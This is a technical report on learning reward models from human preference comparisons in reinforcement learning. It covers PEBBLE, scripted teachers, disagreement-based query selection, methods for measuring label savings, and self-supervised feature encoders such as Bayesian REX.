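# Self-supervised, dynamics-aware and transferred representations for learning rewards from fewer human preference labels

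## How a reward model is learned from comparisons, and how label savings are measured

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward at every step and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes) to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula, so preference-based reinforcement learning learns it from judgements. A teacher watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to give behaviour scores that agree with these choices, and the agent trains on those scores.

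Each answer from the teacher is a preference label. A reward model trained from scratch needs hundreds of labels for simple simulated tasks and tens of thousands for harder ones. The usual way to reduce this number is disagreement sampling, which trains several reward models and asks the teacher only about the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most. Another way is to give the reward model knowledge that requires no labels on the current task, for instance by training it to predict how the environment changes or by starting it from rewards learned on earlier tasks. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many labels it saves beyond those saved by choosing questions well, which is harder to measure than it seems.

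### Once round the loop

In one benchmark task, a simulated walker with a torso and two legs has to learn to walk, but the hand-written reward that comes with the task is flawed. When Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained an agent on this reward in *PEBBLE*, the walker earned the maximum score using only one leg. With 200 answers from a human teacher, they trained one that walked on both legs.

The training loop behind that result comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The policy controls the walker for a while, badly at first, and a buffer stores every state and action. A program cuts this record into short segments (50 time steps for the walker, about one second of video for a human teacher) and picks some pairs. The teacher marks one segment of each pair as better, or both as equally good, and pairs the teacher can't compare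 are discarded. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far, and then the policy trains on the updated scores. This changes how the walker moves, so the buffer fills with new behaviour for the teacher to compare. With a budget of 1,400 labels for the walker, Lee and colleagues asked the teacher about 140 pairs every 20,000 time steps, so the budget ran out after ten rounds.

Some labels have to be collected during training, because the policy reaches states that no early label covered as it improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless volleys repeating the same sequence of shots.

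The contractors in their experiments took three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, 1,400 labels take one to two hours, which is tolerable, but the 50,000 labels that Lee and colleagues allowed for their most demanding robot-arm tasks would take 42 to 69 hours.

### What one label does to the reward model

The reward model gives a score $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ to each state and action, and the score of a segment is the sum over its steps. To connect scores with choices, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 0 depend on the two sums:

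$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labels,

$$L = -\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] \;-\; y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]$$

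where $y$ is (0, 1) if the teacher prefers segment 1, (1, 0) if the teacher prefers segment 0, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

This example comparison uses invented numbers and segments shortened to four steps. In segment 1 the walker takes a stride, and the current reward model gives the steps 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, a total of 1.5. In segment 0 it topples over, and the steps get 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, a total of 0.5. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the stride depends only on the difference between the totals, 1.0, and equals 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the teacher prefers the stride, and 1.31 if the teacher prefers the fall.

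The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in totals is −(1 − 0.73) = −0.27, and every step enters its total with the same weight. The correction is therefore an upward push of 0.27 on the score of each of the four steps in the stride, and an equal downward push on each of the four steps in the fall. If the scores could move independently, applying half of that push would widen the gap from 1.0 to about 2.1 and raise the predicted probability to 0.89. Because the label applies to the whole segment, the loss spreads the credit evenly over its steps and doesn't single out the moment when the foot swung forward or the torso tipped.

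### Why a few labels leave the reward open

The stride's total of 1.5 could come from per-step rewards of 1.5, 0, 0, 0, or 0, 0, 0, 1.5, or countless other splits. All of them fit the label equally well, but policies trained on the first two would be optimized for quite different things. For real walker segments, the label puts one constraint on a hundred per-step numbers. Fifty binary labels carry at most 50 bits in total, while the standard reward network has more than a hundred thousand weights.

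Some of this slack is harmless. Add the same constant to every step and, because the two segments have equal length, it cancels out of every comparison. Christiano and colleagues note that the position of the rewards is underdetermined for this reason, and they rescale the scores to zero mean. A constant also makes no difference to which policy is best, provided that all episodes last equally long. (They removed episodes of variable length from their tasks anyway, on the separate ground that an episode which ends when the robot falls gives away part of the task.)

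Other ambiguities about the reward function remain even with unlimited labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs small decision problems in which two reward functions produce identical preferences between segments but make different actions optimal. This can happen when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives either 0 or some larger reward with equal probability. If the larger reward is 3, the risky action averages 1.5 and the agent should take it. If the larger reward is 1.5, the risky action averages 0.75 and the agent should choose the safe action. A teacher who compares single outcomes without error ranks them in the same order in both cases (larger reward, safe reward, 0), so the labels can't be used to distinguish the two reward functions.

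A teacher who makes errors can reveal more about the reward than one who makes none. Error-free comparisons give only the order of the segments' returns. If the errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, how often the teacher picks one segment over another depends on how far apart their returns are, so the difference can be inferred from the frequency. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses this fact in a proof. However, this inference requires a great many answers, and this report is concerned with learning from 50 or 500 labels.

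With so few labels, the reward model's scores for unlabelled states depend mostly on the network. Because the per-step scores share weights, a label that raises the score of one upright, striding posture also raises the score of every state and action that the network encodes similarly. The network's representation is the vector it produces from a state and action before computing the reward. If postures that lead to similar outcomes are close together in this representation, one label about a stride improves the scores of many strides. If they are not, the teacher has to label them more or less one at a time. Methods that learn the representation without labels can therefore help. They extract no more information from the teacher, but they narrow down which of the many rewards that fit the labels the network will learn.

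### PEBBLE, the baseline that others build on

Lee and colleagues kept the loop and the loss and changed most of what surrounds them.

The agent first explores without any reward from the task. A newly initialised walker twitches on the floor, and asking a teacher to choose between two clips of twitching wastes a question. So for the first 10,000 time steps the agent receives an artificial reward for novelty, $\log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$, where $s_t^k$ is the k-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states in the buffer. This reward is higher for states farther from those already visited, so the agent learns to visit a wider range of states. The first clips the teacher sees therefore contain some variety.

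The agent then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which keeps learning from old experience stored in the buffer. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy has just done. On-policy algorithms cope better with a reward that keeps changing, but they need far more experience. With SAC, each stored step carries a reward assigned by an earlier version of the reward model, and these rewards become stale when the model is updated. PEBBLE therefore rescores the whole buffer after each update. In tests on a four-legged walker with 1,400 labels, relabelling alone brought a large improvement, and the exploration phase improved performance further.

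The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks, each with three layers of 256 units. A final squashing function keeps each per-step score between −1 and 1. This bound matters when the teacher makes no errors, because the loss would otherwise keep falling as long as the score gaps between preferred and rejected segments kept growing. Using an ensemble stabilizes learning and makes disagreement sampling possible. PEBBLE's default was instead to query the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. Later benchmark comparisons mostly run PEBBLE with disagreement sampling, and that combination is the appropriate baseline for any method said to need fewer labels than PEBBLE.

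The "unsupervised pre-training" in PEBBLE's full title trains a policy and fills a buffer with experience, but it does not train the three reward networks. They still have their random starting weights when the teacher answers the first question, and from then on they train only on labelled segments. Exploration saves labels by making the questions better. The buffer also holds thousands of unlabelled transitions that record how the walker's body responds to its actions, but these do not shape the reward model's representation. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses such transitions in a method called REED, which trains the reward network to predict the next state.

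### The tasks and the scripted teachers

Most of the evidence comes from two suites of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite provides the locomotion tasks Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk (four-legged) and Cheetah-run (a flat, two-legged runner). Meta-World provides manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. The manipulation tasks need many more labels. The PEBBLE experiments used 400 to 1,400 labels for locomotion and 2,500 to 50,000 for manipulation, where Lee and colleagues also randomised the starting and goal positions.

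Nobody runs ten repetitions of a 50,000-label experiment with people. A scripted teacher answers instead, a program that knows the benchmark's true reward function, adds up the true reward over each segment, and compares. The first such teachers never erred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, objected that no person is like that, and built a benchmark around six teachers: the perfect one, called the oracle, and five others that each depart from it in a single respect:

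| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the segment with more true reward | No errors |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities | Rationality constant of 1 |
| Mistake | Answers as the oracle does, then sometimes flips the answer | 10% of answers flipped |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which neither segment earns enough | Threshold moves with the policy's average return |
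| Equal | Marks near-ties as ties | Threshold moves with the policy's average return |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Each earlier step counts 0.9 times as much as the next |

The stochastic teacher picks the better of two segments 73% of the time if they differ by 1 unit of true reward, and over 99% of the time if they differ by 5. The myopic teacher gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment about two thirds of the total weight. The equal teacher's threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a segment. If the walker collects 600 in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 30 per 50 steps, so segments whose totals differ by less than 3 count as tied.

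PEBBLE coped reasonably with the teachers that never give a wrong answer and often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. Definitions of a teacher can differ between papers even when the name is the same, so it's worth checking them before comparing results. For example, Metcalf and colleagues describe their skip teacher as one that discards a random 10% of pairs, which differs from refusing to judge bad behaviour.

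In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted labels to equally efficient. The exception was a task with a robot called Ant, where human labels did better because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be a better guide than the benchmark's own reward. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as a scripted set 40% smaller. These ratios are rough because each result with human labels came from a single run, while the scripted results were averaged over several. A tenfold saving with an oracle teacher therefore suggests a substantial saving with people but doesn't establish the same factor.

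### Normalised return

A scripted teacher bases its preferences on a true reward function, so experimenters can score the final policy on that function, which the agent never sees. In the benchmark paper, Lee and colleagues divide this score by that of an ordinary agent trained directly on the true reward to get the normalised return. A value of 1 means that the agent trained on comparisons performs as well as the one trained on the true reward. On Meta-World tasks they instead use the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot arm completes the task.

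Values can exceed 1. With 1,400 labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better than agents given the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was better shaped, giving credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward and so being easier to optimise.

The benchmark paper reports performance at convergence, whereas Metcalf and colleagues average the ratio over the whole of training. Under their definition, a policy that earns half the reference agent's return for the first half of training and matches it from then on scores 0.75, although its final behaviour is as good as the reference agent's. Their score depends on both how fast the agent learns and how well it finally performs, so 0.85 in their tables is not directly comparable to 0.85 at convergence.

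### Label saving, and what does not count as one

Label saving is the number of labels the baseline needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the number the method needs to reach the same level. Papers more often compare performance at a fixed number of labels, and converting that comparison into a label saving requires the baseline's whole curve of performance against number of labels.

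PEBBLE's own results with the oracle teacher and disagreement sampling, as Metcalf and colleagues measured them, make the difference plain:

| Normalised return of PEBBLE | 50 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

A method that matches PEBBLE's 1,000-label score with only 500 labels has a label saving of two. To do this, it must beat PEBBLE's 500-label score by 0.30 on Quadruped-walk and 0.11 on Walker-walk, but by only 0.01 on Cheetah-run, where PEBBLE's score barely improves between 500 and 1,000 labels. Because the standard deviation between runs there is 0.14, a method could appear to save half the labels on Cheetah-run by luck. On Quadruped-walk, even a sizeable gain of 0.20 would not be enough to save half the labels.

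At small budgets, the label saving can be much larger than the gain in score suggests. PEBBLE scores 0.59 on Walker-walk with 250 labels, so a method that tripled its 50-label score to 0.63 would match PEBBLE with between 250 and 500 labels, a fivefold to tenfold saving. The saving can't be calculated when a method scores higher than the baseline ever has. If a method scores 0.95 on Walker-walk with 1,000 labels and no PEBBLE run has reached 0.95, the method is better, but the number of labels it saves is unknown, because PEBBLE might need 2,000 labels to reach that score or might never reach it.

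The baseline's label budget in the fraction should also be the smallest that suffices, but a published experiment may have used more labels than it needed. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, report a twentyfold reduction on Meta-World. They set their budgets at a twentieth of the largest that the PEBBLE experiments used on each task. They show that PEBBLE fails at the reduced budget, but it might succeed at a budget between that and the largest one.

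Their method starts the reward model from comparisons on ten earlier tasks, but the twentyfold figure covers only online labels, the ones the teacher gives on the new task. If people had to label the earlier tasks, those labels should be counted too, divided among the new tasks that benefit. With N earlier labels and n new tasks, the method needs its online labels plus N/n for each new task.

The saving depends heavily on n, the number of new tasks. In a made-up example, the earlier tasks took 20,000 labels in total, and each new task needs 10,000 labels with the baseline but 500 with the method. The method uses 20 times fewer labels if only the new ones are counted. With the earlier labels included, it uses 20,500 for a single new task, roughly double the baseline's 10,000. It breaks even during the third new task, and the saving grows to a factor of 4 after ten new tasks and about 14 after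 a hundred. A company that trains a line of robots might well get close to the headline factor of 20, but a laboratory with one task to teach would do better to skip the pre-training unless the earlier labels already exist.

Comparison labels for earlier tasks sometimes already exist or can be made without human labeling. If old data include reward values, a script can generate any number of comparisons, which is how Hejna and Sadigh made theirs. It would be unfair to count those labels as if people had provided them. But somebody had to write a working reward function for each of the ten earlier tasks, and learning from preferences was meant to avoid that work.

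## What choosing queries by ensemble disagreement saves on its own

Later methods use PEBBLE with disagreement sampling as their baseline, and some of its performance may come from the sampling alone. Experimenters can measure the sampling's contribution by showing the teacher random pairs instead and leaving everything else unchanged. In such tests, the effect of disagreement sampling ranges from a clear gain to a clear loss.

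### Choosing pairs by variance

Before each round of questions, a program draws more random pairs of segments than the teacher will see. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidates for every pair they showed. Each network in the ensemble predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer the first segment, and the program keeps the pairs whose predictions have the largest variance across the networks. For a round of 140 questions, it would score 1,400 candidates, which takes some computation but none of the teacher's time.

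The method needs networks that differ from each other. Christiano and colleagues trained each network on its own random resample of the labels. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that different random starting weights were enough.

In this invented example, three networks evaluate four candidate pairs of walker clips. Each number is a network's predicted probability that the teacher will prefer the first clip.

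| First clip, second clip | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride, fall | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| Fast shuffle, slow upright walk | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.082 |
| Two nearly identical strides | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.0002 |
| Left-leg stride, equally good right-leg stride | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.035 |

Disagreement sampling would query the shuffle first. The labels so far don't determine whether speed or posture matters more, and the three networks have learned different answers.

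The networks are also uncertain about the nearly identical strides, but they all predict about 50% because the clips are equally good, and more labels would not change that. Disagreement sampling therefore ranks this pair last. Entropy sampling, PEBBLE's default, selects pairs with predictions close to 50% and would rank this one second if applied to the networks' mean prediction.

The left-leg and right-leg strides are also equally good, but the networks haven't learned this yet. If the teacher calls them a tie, the label corrects network 1, which overrates the left-leg stride, and network 2, which underrates it. The pushes on them are 0.25 and 0.20 in opposite directions, equal to the distances of their predictions from 0.5. For the nearly identical strides, no push would exceed 0.02, so a tie label would be mostly wasted.

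The scores depend on how the variance is calculated. Shin and colleagues count only which segment each network ranks higher. If a fraction $p$ of the networks rank the first segment higher, the variance is $p(1-p)$. By this formula the last three pairs in the table all score 2/9, so the nearly identical strides seem as useful to ask about as the shuffle. Shin and colleagues used seven networks, which gives a finer scale, but the formula still ignores how far apart the predictions are.

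### Tests against random pairs during training

Christiano and colleagues tested their system with pairs chosen at random instead of by ensemble disagreement, while keeping the ensemble of three networks. They used scripted labels, 700 for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, with five runs per robot task and three per game. They call selection by variance a crude approximation and report that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". This describes some tasks rather than the average, and they show the loss in learning curves without quantifying it. They would have preferred to choose queries by expected value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's performance, but they left this to later work.

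For the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues compared six rules for selecting queries on Quadruped-walk, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs each. Three of the rules were random, disagreement and entropy sampling. The fourth, coverage sampling, spreads the queries out. It joins the states of both segments into one vector and picks pairs so that no candidate is far from a picked one. The two hybrid rules first kept the uncertain pairs, judged by disagreement or by entropy, and then applied coverage sampling to them.

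Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Coverage sampling was no better than random and made selection slower. Lee and colleagues also found that, with the equal teacher, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns, which fits the example of the left-leg and right-leg strides.

Entropy sampling also did well, which is a little surprising because it doesn't distinguish pairs the networks haven't learned about from pairs of equally good clips. Both rules skip questions with obvious answers, such as a stride against a fall, and perhaps much of the gain comes from that. The comparison covers only one robot, though, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary with the task.

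### Tests on fixed datasets with few labels

Shin and colleagues used much smaller query budgets and worked offline. The program picks segments from a fixed dataset of the agent's experience for the teacher to compare, and the policy trains on the same data without acting in the environment.

Shin and colleagues first documented that offline tests of reward learning can be misleading. If the dataset contains only expert behaviour, the policy can do well by copying it, whatever the reward. On expert data from Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a policy trained on the true reward scored 468 and one trained on a constant reward scored 511. The researchers therefore based their main comparison on five tasks where an uninformative reward clearly hurt the policy.

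An oracle teacher labelled a few random pairs to start the ensemble, then more each round. The mazes started with 5 labels and added 1 per round, while Half-Cheetah started with 50 and added 10. The scores below are averages over three runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. The last two columns use the interquartile mean, which here gives two thirds of the weight to the middle run.

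| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Random pairs, interquartile mean | Disagreement, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| Half-Cheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 101.6 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 75.2 | 138.5 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | not given | not given |

On a plain average, disagreement sampling scored 15 to 25 points higher than random pairs on four tasks and 21 points lower on the fifth. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it beat random pairs on all five, but their table and their section on merging traffic contradict this. With the interquartile mean, the gains on the mazes and Half-Cheetah shrink to 7 points or less, so most of the apparent benefit there came from the best or worst of three runs.

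The results also depend on the algorithm that trains the policy. The table uses advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the actions in the dataset but gives more weight to those that led to higher reward. When Shin and colleagues switched to Conservative Q-Learning, another offline algorithm, random pairs gave higher scores than pairs chosen by disagreement on both mazes (87.0 to 54.8 and 41.1 to 33.1).

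They also varied the number of random labels that the ensemble received before it began choosing queries. On Half-Cheetah with 50 initial labels, disagreement sampling scored 41.6 and random sampling 34.2. Its lead was smaller with 25 and 100 initial labels. They think 25 labels are too few to make the ensemble's disagreement informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selecting queries by disagreement. If this is right, disagreement sampling helps most with an intermediate number of initial labels, and that number depends on the task. The evidence comes from one task, with three runs per setting.

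The one test with people showed no gain from choosing queries by disagreement. Six participants each labelled 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and Shin and colleagues then trained on 15 of each person's labels, picked either at random or by disagreement. The average scores were 119.8 for random pairs and 117.3 for disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When they pooled all 600 labels and picked 15 from the pool, random pairs scored 122.5 and disagreement scored 122.6. The ensemble couldn't update fast enough between questions, so they had to collect the labels in advance and choose from a small pool. They expect larger pools to favour disagreement, and the pooled result weakly supports this.

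### Is it better than random in practice?

Hejna and Sadigh justify pre-training by claiming that active methods are "not significantly more data efficient than random sampling in practice". They are referring to methods that use simple or linear reward models. One of the two papers they cite studies active learning for answering questions about images, and the other studies practical obstacles to active learning in general. Neither is about preference-based reinforcement learning. Their own system also selects pairs by disagreement, which helped on some tasks in their tests and made no difference on others.

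Similarly, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that elaborate selection rules often beat random choice only marginally. Their sources, the PEBBLE paper and a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues, are closer to the subject.

*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, reports a similar result in a more recent test. It compared random sampling with an entropy rule that picked from ten times as many candidates. The entropy rule brought a modest gain, and random sampling recovered most of the achievable return. The amount of behaviour in each question mattered more than which segments were chosen. Christiano and colleagues had similarly found that, with people, longer clips were much more helpful per comparison, though less helpful per frame. Lengthening the clips can thus save labels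 without any selection rule, but it increases viewing time.

The claim is too strong in general, because B-Pref found a real advantage for disagreement sampling with ten runs per rule, and the advantage on the kitchen task is large. But the claim is still a fair warning about any particular task, since nobody can reliably tell in advance whether disagreement sampling will help, do nothing or hurt.

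### When an uncertain pair is the wrong question

Before the first label, the networks differ only in their random starting weights, so their disagreement carries no information about the task. In B-Pref's locomotion experiments, each round used a tenth of the budget, so the first tenth of the labels went to pairs picked before the ensemble had learned anything. Later, because the networks share the same architecture and labels, they may all make the same wrong prediction for a pair showing a posture that no label covers, and disagreement sampling then skips that pair.

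Choosing queries with a poor estimate of uncertainty can work worse than choosing them at random. Shin and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a method that needs less computation, running a single network 30 times with random parts of it switched off. Choosing pairs by disagreement among those runs scored 53 on the medium maze and 49 on the kitchen task, while choosing pairs at random scored 72 and 80.

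Hejna and Sadigh found that the pairs an ensemble disagreed on most often looked identical to human teachers, for example two clips of a robot arm with slightly different joint positions. This problem doesn't show up in most published tests because they use an oracle teacher, which answers correctly however small the difference. Hejna and Sadigh let their human teachers skip questions and mixed in more random pairs, but both remedies give up part of the selection rule's intended benefit.

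A query can be clear and its answer informative, yet concern behaviour that no longer matters. Long after a walker has learned to stand, PEBBLE's buffer may still hold thousands of old clips of it thrashing on the floor, and the networks may disagree strongly about which clip is better. The answer would improve the reward model on average over the buffer but would hardly change how the walker moves next.

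Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE with random and with disagreement sampling on a task in which a point has to cross a 10-by-10-unit square and reach a goal as fast as possible. They plotted the selected segments over the area that the current policy visited and found that both rules mostly picked segments outside it. They call this query-policy misalignment. The agent learned faster when they picked recent segments instead.

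Hu and colleagues' remedy, QPA, takes only a few lines of code. It draws questions from the agent's most recent trajectories and trains the policy on a mixture of recent experience and the whole buffer. Performance on locomotion tasks fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer to cover older behaviour, which might include something good that the policy has abandoned.

(The problem is partly a side effect of PEBBLE's design. Christiano and colleagues took their pairs from the trajectories that the policy was producing at the time. But since disagreement sampling hurt some of their tasks too, old clips can't be the whole explanation.)

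The merging-traffic task from the offline benchmark also shows that an accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy. After ten rounds, the reward model trained on disagreement pairs predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 84% for the one trained on random pairs. But the policy trained with the more accurate model scored only 89, compared with 110 for the other. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore an unreliable substitute for policy performance when comparing methods.

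### SENIOR, a rule based on visible motion

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, choose pairs that should be easy to tell apart. Their rule doesn't use the reward model at all. It first asks whether the robot's hand moves much in either clip. For each clip it estimates how densely the hand's positions cluster, adds up the densities and takes the inverse:

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p_t \in \sigma^0} \hat f_{\sigma^0}(p_t) + \sum_{p_t \in \sigma^1} \hat f_{\sigma^1}(p_t)}$$

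Here $p_t$ is the hand's position at step $t$, and $\hat f_{\sigma}$ is the density estimated from all positions in segment $\sigma$. If the hand hovers in one place, the density is high and $m$ is low. The rule keeps the 30% of candidate pairs with the highest $m$.

It then finds the main direction of motion in each clip by principal component analysis, a standard way to find the line along which points vary most, and multiplies the two directions:

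$$d = v^0 \cdot v^1$$

If both hands move the same way, $d$ is 1. If one moves sideways and the other upwards, $d$ is 0. The teacher gets the pairs with the lowest $d$. (Principal component analysis finds a line, not which way the hand travels along it, so the sign of $d$ depends on a convention in the software. Two identical motions could score −1 under an unlucky one.)

The full SENIOR system also gives the agent an exploration bonus for visiting states that are common in the labelled clips but rare in its own recent experience. Ni and colleagues tested it on six Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher and five runs, using 250 labels for four tasks and 1,000 for the other two. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average final success rate from 53% to 86%. That PEBBLE baseline used entropy sampling, so the fairer comparison for disagreement sampling is with Meta-Reward-Net, which chose its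 pairs by disagreement. Meta-Reward-Net also tunes the reward model by how well the agent's value estimates fit the labels. Adding SENIOR raised its success rate from 54% to 97%.

Ni and colleagues claim at least a fourfold gain in label efficiency. On their example task, locking a door, SENIOR came close to 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Part of this gain may come from SENIOR's exploration bonus. The system still beat Meta-Reward-Net when they removed either the bonus or the query selection rule. The selection rule accounted for most of the gain on the door lock, but the bonus contributed more on pressing a handle. A fourfold saving from better queries therefore looks possible, but as the best case on one task.

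The same experiments also tested QPA, which averaged 53%, the same as PEBBLE, but the two differed widely on individual tasks. QPA reached 80% on pressing a handle, where PEBBLE reached 42%, and 26% on closing a window, where PEBBLE reached 60%. Asking only about recent behaviour is evidently no safer than asking about uncertain behaviour. These figures come from researchers who were proposing a competing method and had less reason to tune QPA than their own system.

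SENIOR's rule favors large movements on the assumption that they matter to the teacher, so it would miss the informative clips in a task unlike these, such as holding a cup still. Ni and colleagues also argue that the pairs it selects are easier for people to judge, but they tested the rule with a scripted teacher, for which every comparison is equally easy. If people do find the pairs easier, the benefit with human teachers could be larger.

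### The saving that later methods have to beat

Most of these experiments compare scores at a fixed number of labels, so they don't measure how many labels disagreement sampling saves. Shin and colleagues' Half-Cheetah results allow a rough estimate because they also varied the number of labels per round. Starting from 50 labels, random sampling scored 10.0 with 5 new labels per round and 34.2 with 10, while disagreement sampling scored 31.1 with 5. By interpolation, random sampling would need about 9.4 labels per round to match that score. Over ten to fifteen rounds, including the initial 50, random sampling would use 144 to 190 labels and disagreement sampling 100 to 125, a reduction by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

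The estimate is fragile because the score of disagreement sampling fell from 41.6 to 32.5 when the labels per round doubled from 10 to 20, a bigger change than the gap between the two sampling rules at 10. A reasonable working range for the label savings factor of disagreement sampling over random pairs is from slightly below 1, where it needs more labels than random pairs, to about 1.5, with 2 as a generous upper limit. In the only direct comparison with human teachers, the factor was about 1.

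Most methods that give the reward model outside knowledge also choose queries by ensemble disagreement. If the baseline does too, its label count already includes the saving from disagreement sampling, so a saving factor reliably above 1 is an additional gain. If the baseline chooses queries at random, disagreement sampling alone could account for a factor of 1.5 to 2, and only a larger saving can be attributed to the method's representation.

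The savings from disagreement sampling and from outside knowledge don't necessarily multiply, because outside knowledge also changes which pairs the ensemble disagrees about. In the extreme case, networks that all start from the same pretrained weights make identical predictions, so their disagreement is zero until training makes their predictions differ. The cleanest experiment would run both the baseline and the new method with random sampling, and again with disagreement sampling.

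## Frozen self-supervised features: Bayesian REX, and whether such features match what people value

An encoder network can learn to compress what the agent observes into a short list of numbers, called features, before a teacher gives any preference labels. The designers then freeze the encoder and use the labels only to learn how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) built such a system for Atari games, called Bayesian REX, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They mainly wanted to measure how uncertain a learned reward is, but the design should also need few labels, provided the features include what the teacher cares about.

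### Twelve ranked games and a weighted sum

Bayesian REX learns from 12 recorded games played by partly trained agents and ranked by final score. The ranking gives 66 pairwise comparisons. Bayesian REX masks the score and the number of lives in the recordings so that the encoder can't read them off the screen.

The encoder turns four consecutive greyscale frames, 28,224 pixel values in all, into 64 features, written $\phi(s)$. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the return of a whole game $\tau$ depends only on the game's feature totals:

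$$\hat r(s) = w^\top \phi(s), \qquad \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r(s) = w^\top \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s)$$

A program computes the totals once per game and can then test a candidate weight vector $w$ against all 66 comparisons with fewer than a thousand multiplications. It searches in small random steps, always accepting a step that fits the comparisons better under the Bradley-Terry formula and sometimes accepting one that fits worse. The vectors it passes through are a sample of the rewards that are plausible given the rankings. A laptop produced 100,000 of them in about five minutes, while an older Bayesian method needs more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for each one. The agent then trains on either the average of the sampled vectors or the one that fits best.

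### What each pre-training task keeps

Brown and colleagues could have trained the encoder on the rankings alone, but they worried that so few comparisons would teach it features that fit these 12 games and miss what the reward depends on. They added four tasks whose targets come from the recordings themselves. (Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, had already listed the four as candidates.) Each task favours different information:

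| Task | What the network predicts | What the features must keep | What they may drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | The action taken between two consecutive states | The movement of the player's own ship or paddle | Enemies, bricks, other cars |
| Forward dynamics | The next state, from the current features and the action | Whatever is about to change | Things that never change, and things too random to predict |
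| Temporal distance | The number of steps between two states of one game | Signs of long-run progress, such as missing bricks | Positions that don't reveal how far the game has got |
| Autoencoding | The original frames, from the features alone | Whatever covers many pixels | Small objects such as a ball or a bullet |

In the version of forward dynamics that Brown and colleagues ran, the model predicts the next state's features rather than its pixels, so an encoder that gave the same 64 numbers for every screen would allow perfect prediction. This failure is called representation collapse. The other tasks prevent it here, because neither the action nor the frame can be recovered from constant features.

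Every task except autoencoding uses a single linear layer to make its prediction from the features. Brown and colleagues chose this so that the features would hold information in a form a weighted sum can use, since the reward is also a weighted sum of the features.

Brown and colleagues also plotted the features during play. In Breakout, breaking a brick often produced a small spike, and many features drifted steadily as the game went on. In Space Invaders, the images reconstructed from the features tracked the enemy ships but not the player's ship. They think the features probably still contained information about the player's ship, because inverse dynamics depends on it.

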